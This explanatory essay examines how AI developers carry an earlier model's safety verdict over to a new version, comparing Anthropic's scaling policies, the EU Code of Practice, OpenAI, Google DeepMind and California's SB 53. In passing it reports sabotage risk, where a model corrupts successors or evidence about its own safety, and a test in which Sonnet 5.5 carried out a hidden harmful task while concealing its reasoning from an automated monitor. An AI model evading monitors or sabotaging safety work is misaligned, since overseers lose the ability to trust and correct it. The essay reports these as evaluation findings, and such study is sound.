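# Comparing a New AI Model Version with a Tested One in Place of a Full Safety Assessment

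## What a full assessment involves and how a comparison can replace it

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. A full assessment is the complete set of tests and analysis that a developer applies to a model's severe risks, and it includes slow, expensive work with human experts. Developers do not repeat all of it for every version. When a new model appears no more capable than one they have already assessed, they may keep the earlier conclusion and skip some of the tests. The comparison argument is that the new model needs less testing because it is no more capable than the already assessed model, which is called the reference model.

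### What developers test for

A developer first has to decide what would count as dangerous. Many publish a policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a new weapon.

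Anthropic sets another threshold for automated AI research, because models that speed up AI development would also bring the other dangers sooner. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Sabotage by the model itself is a separate risk. A developer that relies on a model for its own work gives it access to code, training runs and safety tests, and the model could in principle use that access to corrupt its successors or the evidence about its own safety. To assess this risk, testers have to examine propensity (what a model tends to do) as well as capability (what it is able to do).

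Developers also test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, including finding flaws in software and writing working code that exploits them. Cyberattack is one of four risks that companies commit to assess when they sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 document that helps them show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The other three are loss of human control over a model, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

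### What a full assessment contains

The tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, illustrate the parts of a full assessment. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable for general use with extra safeguards and Mythos for vetted users. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the tests and safety findings for both, the biology work combined automated tests with exercises run by people. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks about obtaining a virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

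Some of these scores came from an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual safety training, because a model that declines a question looks weaker than it is. Using such a version is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computation or further training.

Automated tests are quick, especially lightweight benchmarks, which are cheap to run and need no human participants. But their scores can be misleading. Anthropic ran a test on Mythos 5.1 from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which involves designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

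Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, catches things that automated scoring misses. Anthropic's specialists rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0, which suggests that a single score from a small panel is not very reliable. The specialists' descriptions were more useful than their ratings. They reported dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses, tenfold errors of scale, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when a user challenged it.

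An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes one design in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some with only ordinary resources, and the difference in success is the uplift. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for each model.

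Anthropic's largest human exercise for Mythos 5.1 had no control group without the model. Five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. All the teams had the model, so the exercise compared plant-disease specialists with generalists. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

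Outside evaluators add a check on the developer's own work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how well Mythos 5.1 can do AI research (METR, 2026). It had 10 business days of access to the model and ran a small number of its own tasks. The check was limited because most of the evidence came from Anthropic, the model's developer, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

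Finally, someone has to reach a verdict from all this evidence. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. Its automated biology scores were modestly higher than those of the previous models, but Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2. That judgement rested mostly on what human testers had seen the model do. It produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

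There is no formula for this step. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that such verdicts are ultimately "a function of vibes". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an expert exercise on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. The complaint is fair, and it matters for any comparison because the new model inherits a judgement of this kind, not a measurement.

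### What it costs, and how often the bill arrives

The European Code calls for evaluators to have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse each evaluation, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also expects evaluators to have a doctorate or comparable experience in the field. Developers work faster. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a comparison using mostly automated benchmarks takes days, and that testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half the European figure, and called its result preliminary.

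Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Sonnet 5.5 also came out in September, and the small model Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Counting each Fable and Mythos pair once, that makes eight releases in 153 days, or one about every 22 days. An assessment that takes twenty business days, or four weeks, would last longer than the average gap between releases.

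Developers can run evaluations in parallel and start them on an unfinished model, so the release schedule does not rule out full assessments, but it does make them overlap. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, one day after the release of Opus 5.5 and nearly seven weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2. Expert panels are harder to scale up than computing, and developers drop the human work first. Anthropic (2026) reports that it gave Haiku 5.5 only automated biology tests, with no human experts or participants, because the model was not at the frontier.

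### The argument in four premises

Developers seldom write the comparison argument out in full. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, being less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the summary of severe risks opens by observing that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Several assumptions stand between sentences like these and a safety verdict. Spelled out, the argument runs:

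1. The developer properly assessed the reference model and accepted its risk.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests that track the dangerous ability.
3. The testers drew out both models equally well, and the scores are precise enough to compare.
4. Nothing else about the new model raises the risk.

Therefore the earlier verdict carries over to the new model.

The logic is a chain of inequalities. Let D be a model's true dangerous ability, and let X be everything else that bears on its risk: its propensities, the tools it can use, the safeguards around it, the people who can reach it. Risk is then some function R(D, X). Lower or equal scores, on the right tests and with equal elicitation, give D(new) ≤ D(reference). If X is no worse for the new model, and if risk never falls as ability rises, then

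R(new) ≤ R(reference) ≤ the level the developer accepts.

The right-hand inequality is the first premise. Nobody has measured R(new), so any mistake about the reference model carries over in full to its successor. The argument also assumes that risk never falls as ability rises. This is reasonable for weapons, where a less able assistant is less useful to a criminal. It is less reliable for sabotage and accidents, and Anthropic notes in its summary for Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk.

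Anthropic used this kind of comparison for Sonnet 5.5. It had assessed Opus 5.5 and found it below the higher thresholds for weapons and for autonomous research. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most of the tests and scored 167.93 against Opus 5.5's 169.12 on the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic therefore applied the same conclusion to Sonnet 5.5. Even if the verdict on Opus 5.5 is right, extending it to Sonnet 5.5 depends on whether being less capable on "most" tests is enough, whether the 1.19-point gap is larger than the noise in the index, and whether Sonnet 5.5 behaves differently in ways that capability scores don't measure. Anthropic examined the last question separately by testing whether the model could carry out a hidden harmful task while an automated monitor watched. With its reasoning concealed from the monitor, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded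 less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than the older Sonnet 5.

A developer can carry over two kinds of conclusion from the reference model to the new one. If the developer found the reference model safe without special protections, the new model needs none either. If it found the reference model dangerous but adequately safeguarded, the new model needs similar safeguards for the conclusion to hold, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Anthropic carried over both kinds for Haiku 5.5. It judged the model to be below CB-2 by comparison with stronger models that were also below CB-2, and released it as a CB-1 model with the same weapons safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

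A comparison can also be used to infer that a new model has dangerous abilities, which is much easier to accept than inferring that it lacks them. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities partly because it was generally more capable than earlier models that the company already treated that way. Wrongly inferring that a model has dangerous abilities leads to some unnecessary protection, while wrongly inferring that it lacks them leads to a dangerous model being released with too little protection.

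The amount of testing a developer can skip after a successful argument varies. Companies set their own criteria for when to skip the most resource-intensive work, and the European Code has written conditions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but developers still have to run the new model on the lightweight benchmarks. They tend to drop the testing that involves people, which decided the CB-2 question for Mythos 5.1.

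### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with it

An absolute claim is about one model and needs no reference model, for example "This model cannot guide a novice through the laboratory work, so it cannot help a novice make a weapon." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes such a claim, that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test of real engineering problems, while Anthropic expects a true substitute to reach 85%. The card also compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, so a verdict can rest on both absolute and comparative claims.

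If poor elicitation makes every model score ten points too low, a ranking of two models is still correct because the error is the same for both. An absolute claim that a model falls below a threshold could be wrong, however, because the model's true score may be above the threshold. But the comparison relies on someone having judged the reference model correctly, and poor elicitation could have distorted that judgement too.

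In an argument from competitors, a developer claims that releasing its model changes little because a rival's public model already gives the same help. This can be true of a very dangerous model, because the claim is only about the difference the release makes to the world. A comparison with an accepted model starts from the premise that the accepted model was properly assessed, but the rival may have assessed its model badly or not at all. Two developers could each cite the other's model and both be right that their own release changes little, even if no one has shown that either model is safe.

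Company policy has nonetheless come to take competitors into account in a related way. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

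Developers can space tests by the computation used to train a model, rather than by what the finished model can do. A developer might decide, for example, that the next round can wait because the new model took only twice the training computation of the last one tested. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers skip assessment for models below a set amount of training computation, unless the model has a specialised purpose, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the European Code, training computation is one of several triggers a company may choose for lighter tests during development.

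A developer knows how much computation a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to benchmark. But training computation is weaker evidence of safety than a comparison of benchmark scores, because better algorithms and further training afterwards both get more ability out of the same training run. A model can also gain from more test-time compute, the computation it uses while answering, which a count of training computation leaves out.

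## Rules that accept a comparison with an earlier model

Comparing a new model with a tested one saves a developer work only if a rule accepts the comparison. The European Code of Practice has the most exact rule. AI companies' own safety policies have looser ones, and US state laws depend on whether a model is new or substantially modified. The rules differ widely in how much more capable a new model can be before the earlier assessment no longer applies, and in what the developer can leave out when it does apply.

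### The European test

The Code is voluntary, but most of the large Western developers have signed it. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 10 July 2025 as the Code's publication date and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta is not listed. Signing makes it easier to comply with the AI Act, so signatories have a practical interest in how the Code treats a modest upgrade.

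Appendix 2.2 of the European Commission's safety chapter contains the test. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have been through the full process itself, if three conditions hold:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could come about.
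2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

The developer applies this test to one risk at a time. A model can therefore be similarly safe for large-scale manipulation but not for cyberattack, which is sensible because models improve unevenly. The test also compares single versions of models, so a developer that sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, must make two comparisons.

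The condition on scores applies to all relevant benchmarks, so a model that scores below the reference on nine and clearly above it on the tenth does not meet it. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 held on most tests, but it would not meet this condition if any of the exceptions was a relevant benchmark.

The next sentence of the Code removes much of that strictness by letting developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. The allowance for error covers scores that differ by chance when the models are equally able, while this second allowance covers real improvements that the developer believes to be harmless. The reasoning here is close to circular, because to know how much danger an improvement adds, a developer needs the kind of evidence that a full assessment produces.

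A comparison's margin is the largest capability increase it may overlook. The Code doesn't give a figure for it. The Code also uses the term "safety margin" for an allowance in the other direction, which must leave enough room for measurement errors and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test and the new one 61%. The comparison's margin might let the new model through, while a wide safety margin might require a score clearly below 60%. Developers have to reconcile the two, and could do so very differently without breaking the rule.

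Appendix 2.2 does not explicitly require developers to test both models equally hard, but it does so indirectly through a cross-reference to the Code's general rules for evaluations. Developers must run the benchmarks under those rules, which require state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what a realistic attacker could manage. The rules do not apply to the lighter checks that developers run at intervals during a model's life, so a developer cannot simply reuse scores from those checks. Even under the same rules, the two models may not be tested equally hard, because elicitation improves over time and a reference model tested a year ago was tested with the methods available then.

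The Code's condition on differences covers the models' architecture, propensities, tools, access and safeguards. It is close to the fourth premise of the comparison argument, that nothing else about the new model raises the risk, but it is weaker because it rules out only *known* differences that the developer could reasonably foresee would matter. A developer that has looked hard for new propensities is more likely to know of one, and so to fail the condition, than a developer that has not.

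### What the European status removes

A similarly safe or safer model escapes four duties:

- **Outside evaluation.** Developers must otherwise have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment.
- **Outside access after release.** Developers must otherwise give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
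- **Six-monthly updates.** Developers must otherwise send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a fresh report at least every six months on each of their most capable models. This exemption applies only if the model passes the test for every risk the developer has identified.
- **Published summaries.** Developers must otherwise publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. If all of a company's models are similarly safe or safer, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

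All four are ways for people outside the company to check its work or learn about it. The Code has no equally explicit exemption from the developer's own testing. It requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing that might turn up unexpected behaviour, with no exception for similar models. However, signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. The drafters evidently expected the developer's own work to shrink as well, but they did not specify by how much. The Code mentions uplift trials only as one example of an evaluation method, so a developer could probably leave them out without relying on the comparison.

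The developer still has to identify the new model's risks and run the benchmarks. In its report to the AI Office, it must justify both its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similarly safe. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but the Office can allow 15 more business days if the developer supplies an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer does not need the Office's approval before release.

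A developer exempt from six-monthly updates must still revise the report when something undermines the case for safety, such as new tools, further training, more test-time compute, a serious incident, or better evaluation methods that show the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A model can also stop qualifying as a reference model later. The developer then has six months to find another reference model that supports the comparison, or to do the work it skipped. A company releasing models as often as Anthropic has since June, about one every 22 days, could release eight more in that time. Appendix 2.2 does not require the developer to take the affected model off the market during those six months, but other parts of the Code do if the developer finds the risk unacceptable.

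The Code has a separate comparison for security, meaning protection against theft of the model. The entire security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reference model can come from any company, and nobody needs to have assessed it. This rule applies the argument from competitors to theft, where it works well because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than one they can download for free.

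The European wording may spread through company policies. METR (2025), a template for a company safety framework, draws mainly on the Code and has a section on similarly safe or safer models.

### Anthropic's trigger before 2026

Anthropic used to have numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two stages of testing. A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive one. If it was not, "no further testing is necessary". A model was notably more capable if it met either of two criteria:

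- It did notably better on automated tests in the dangerous domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain worth at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of further training and improved elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gain of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. Anthropic measured the other improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither criterion.

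An illustration in the later version 3.4 helps to show how large a fourfold gain is. There Anthropic supposes that in a normal year training computation grows threefold and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate a fourfold gain takes

ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months, and the six-month limit would come first. If the pace doubled, so that one year brought two years' progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. The fourfold gain would then take less than four months. Measured this way, Anthropic's old margin was worth several months of progress at the frontier, where the European margin is close to zero.

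Such a wide margin is defensible if the reference model was far below the danger level. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. A fourfold gain between tests fits inside that buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer figure and kept the fourfold one. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Dropping the figure was honest, but it removed the reason for thinking that a fourfold gain was small enough. The policy then required only, in general terms, that models be "sufficiently far" below the thresholds.

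Anthropic extended the calendar limit from three months to six at the same time. Its last round of evaluations under the old rule had finished three days late, and the company said the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. The trade-off is reasonable if the longer interval leads to better tests.

Unlike its successor, the old rule kept the last *comprehensively* assessed model as the reference point, so small gains added up. Suppose that three successive releases each have 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. The second has 3.2 times the effective compute of the reference model and doesn't need a comprehensive assessment, but the third has 5.8 times and does. If Anthropic had compared each release only with its predecessor, none of the three would have needed one.

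### Anthropic's trigger since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced the two-stage assessment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, a comparison with earlier models determines whether a new model needs its own published risk analysis. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes this analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Version 3.4 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

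Anthropic compares its public models by capability, but it compares models used only inside the company by risk. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed. Comparing risk is better in principle because it can account for changes in what a model tends to do or what it has access to, but it is harder to check because there is no score for risk.

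The next Risk Report still covers a model that falls short of the trigger, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. In the meantime, each release comes with a system card, but the policy does not specify how thorough the testing behind that card must be.

The phrase "all models" means that Anthropic compares a new model with the strongest model it has analysed, even one from a different product line. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as its best Sonnet so far but says it does not advance the company's capability frontier, because the Opus and Mythos models are stronger. Anthropic also rates the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 is therefore a step up from Sonnet 4.6 in ability and in this kind of risk, but it is unremarkable compared with Mythos,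 which is the comparison the policy uses.

System cards count as public analyses under version 3.4, so the reference point also rises with almost every release. Anthropic's models could become much more capable through a long series of moderate steps without any one model being significantly more capable than all those before it. Each would have a system card, but none would trigger the extra analysis.

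Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why gradual change matters, because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the pace of progress depends on a series of models. If each release is only slightly better than the last but releases come twice as often, every model passes a comparison with its predecessor while the pace doubles.

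Version 3.4 still appears to be the current text. According to Zinner, the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was the company's August risk report. The rule for public releases may see little use for a while. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. During the pause, the rule for internal models is more likely to matter.

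Anthropic makes all these determinations itself. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). An outside reviewer can at least try to recalculate a number such as four times the effective compute, but can only dispute a judgement about whether a model is "significantly more capable".

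### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the state laws

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. It covers an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) only if the model's capability has risen by an unexpectedly significant amount. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing its parameters or letting customers train it further. Benchmark scores would not show these changes, because the model is the same and only the people who can alter it have changed.

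Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind first used numerical thresholds to decide when to evaluate its models. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), it aimed to evaluate them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It later dropped both figures. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its stated practice was to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and to assess later versions only if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

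California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning. A new model above that threshold needs a report even if it is no more capable than its predecessor. Comparison with an earlier model matters only for modified versions, where the test is how much the developer has changed the model.

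The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, the largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to count as substantial. This requirement may be useful because the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. But developers can be held to a clear criterion, which gives them a reason to write a vague one. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically bind it in California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's law.

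The table sets the rules side by side. The dates are those of the versions described above.

| Rule | Who decides | What is compared | How large a gain is tolerated | What is waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice (July 2025) | The developer, with a written justification to the AI Office | Risk scenarios, all relevant lightweight benchmarks and known differences, for each risk | Measurement error, plus minor gains that add no material risk | Outside evaluation, outside access after release, six-monthly updates, published summaries |
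| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic | Automated tests in dangerous domains, and time elapsed, since the last comprehensive assessment | Less than four times the effective compute and less than six months of improvements | All further testing |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic | Capability (public models) or risk (internal models), against all models already analysed in public | Anything short of "significantly" more | A separate risk analysis between Risk Reports |
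| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | OpenAI | An update's capability, and whether existing reports still apply | For incremental updates and distilled models, anything short of an unexpectedly significant increase | Assessment under the framework |
| Google DeepMind, practice as of November 2025 | Google DeepMind | A later version against the model already assessed | Anything short of meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | A further risk assessment |
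| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | The developer, by criteria that the largest developers must publish | The extent of the modification | Anything short of "substantially modified" | A new transparency report |

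## What must be true of the earlier model

All of these rules assume the verdict on the earlier model is correct, so even a careful comparison will repeat any mistake in it. Someone must also have done the expensive testing on the earlier model, or a developer that skips it on the new one will have no such evidence about either.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for judging how well a developer can know its reference model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. In May the company used it as the reference for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model released to everyone.

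### How Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview

For the biological assessment, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists probe the model for help with catastrophic weapons and rate it from 0 to 4, the scale it later used for Mythos 5.1. A median of 2 would point to CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would point to CB-2, the threshold for new ones. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4, so the model met the mark for CB-1 but fell well short of the one for CB-2.

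Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Six people worked with only the internet, ten with the older Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 fatal mistakes and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Anthropic would have called an average below 1.8 notable. But an earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and results from groups this small probably aren't reliable enough to rank similar models.

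In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

Even this assessment contained a comparison argument. The human tests take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version from the same training run, with the safety training removed. It used automated tests to show that this version was about as capable as the released one. The gap between the two versions is presumably small, but the human tests provide only indirect evidence about the reference model.

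The conclusion about automated AI research had weaker support. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks, because a model that failed them could hardly replace its researchers. Mythos Preview did so well that the tasks could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic then compared the recent pace of improvement on its capability index with the earlier pace. The recent pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the analysts split the trend. A doubling would meet the threshold if AI caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research explained the gains, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

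Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff members. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its tools. The company suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold any this time. An outside tester found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester had too little time and treated the result as a minimum.

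Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". It relied mainly on the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on daily use of the model inside the company, that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

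The weapons verdict is better supported than the research verdict, because Anthropic had a numerical criterion for it and the experts' ratings were far from it. The research verdict rests largely on one official's informed impression, which outsiders cannot check.

### What later models inherited

Anthropic applied its earlier verdicts on AI research and weapons to Opus 4.8. It said the AI research conclusions "carry over directly" because the new model ranked below Mythos Preview on the capability index, and it did not repeat the staff survey. For weapons, it ran only automated tests and repeated its conclusions about Mythos Preview.

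*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this reasoning requires Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than Mythos Preview on any relevant axis, and that it scored higher on two tests. Even if Opus 4.8 had never scored higher, the doubt about Mythos Preview would carry over to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is 90% sure of its verdict on the reference model and 95% sure that the new model is no more dangerous. If the two judgements are independent, the argument supports about 86% confidence in the new model (0.90 × 0.95). Certainty about the comparison would raise that only to 90%.

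Fresh evidence about the new model can add to this. Anthropic collected examples of Opus 4.8's mistakes in research work from about 5,600 sessions. Early results from new weapons tests also made the company somewhat more confident about all its existing models.

The threshold changed between the two assessments. In April, CB-2 meant significantly helping people to make weapons with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. The version in force since May requires a model to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, but it covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. It therefore sets a higher bar for the help a model must give and a lower one for the harm. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification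 and believes that its earlier arguments still hold. That is plausible for the help, which its experts had rated directly, but less certain for the harm, because Anthropic had asked those experts to explore events significantly worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic also found that one score for the reference model, Mythos Preview, was faulty. The model had done badly on a test of designing DNA that evades screening, and in May Anthropic attributed this mainly to a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach. An error of this kind makes the comparison stricter, because the new model has to stay under a lower score. It also makes the original verdict on the reference model too lenient, because that model is more capable than its score suggested. The error had little effect here because Anthropic does not use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

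Verdicts on reference models can also become less favourable over time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of Mythos Preview causing serious harm through its own misbehaviour as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic justified the low rating partly by noting that earlier models had shown no sign of hidden harmful goals and that it had trained this one in a broadly similar way. It gave that argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was unusually large. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not think they posed significant risks at this level of capability.

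In May Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not raise the risk beyond this assessment. By September it was rating the same kind of risk for Mythos 5.1 as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. If those incidents made Anthropic less sure of what its tests reveal, they also weaken its verdicts on earlier models.

By then the reference model had also changed. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described one judgement about weapons as "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, three months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, as the reference for Opus 5. This reference was stronger than the earlier one and had been harder to assess.

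### What the European Code requires of a reference model

Companies choose their own reference models, but the European Commission limits the choice for developers that use its Code. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if:

1. it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment process, its developer has found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report;
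2. the developer has enough insight into the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards; and
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The Code requires a developer to have enough insight into the earlier model, which rules out most competitors' models. It presumes that developers know their own models well enough. To use another developer's model, a company needs all the information required to assess that model fully, including its parameters. A company therefore cannot avoid a full assessment by claiming that its model is no riskier than a competitor's closed model.

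The exemption for older models is the weakest part. A model from early 2025 can be a reference even if nobody ran an uplift trial on it or had experts probe it. The condition about other grounds for doubt still applies, but a developer that tested an old model lightly is less likely to have found any. In defence of the exemption, these models have at least been in public use, and the Code could not have required its own process before it existed. A new model that does no better than one from early 2025 is also far behind the frontier, so the exemption becomes less useful to the leading developers every month. It will probably matter most for small, cheap models.

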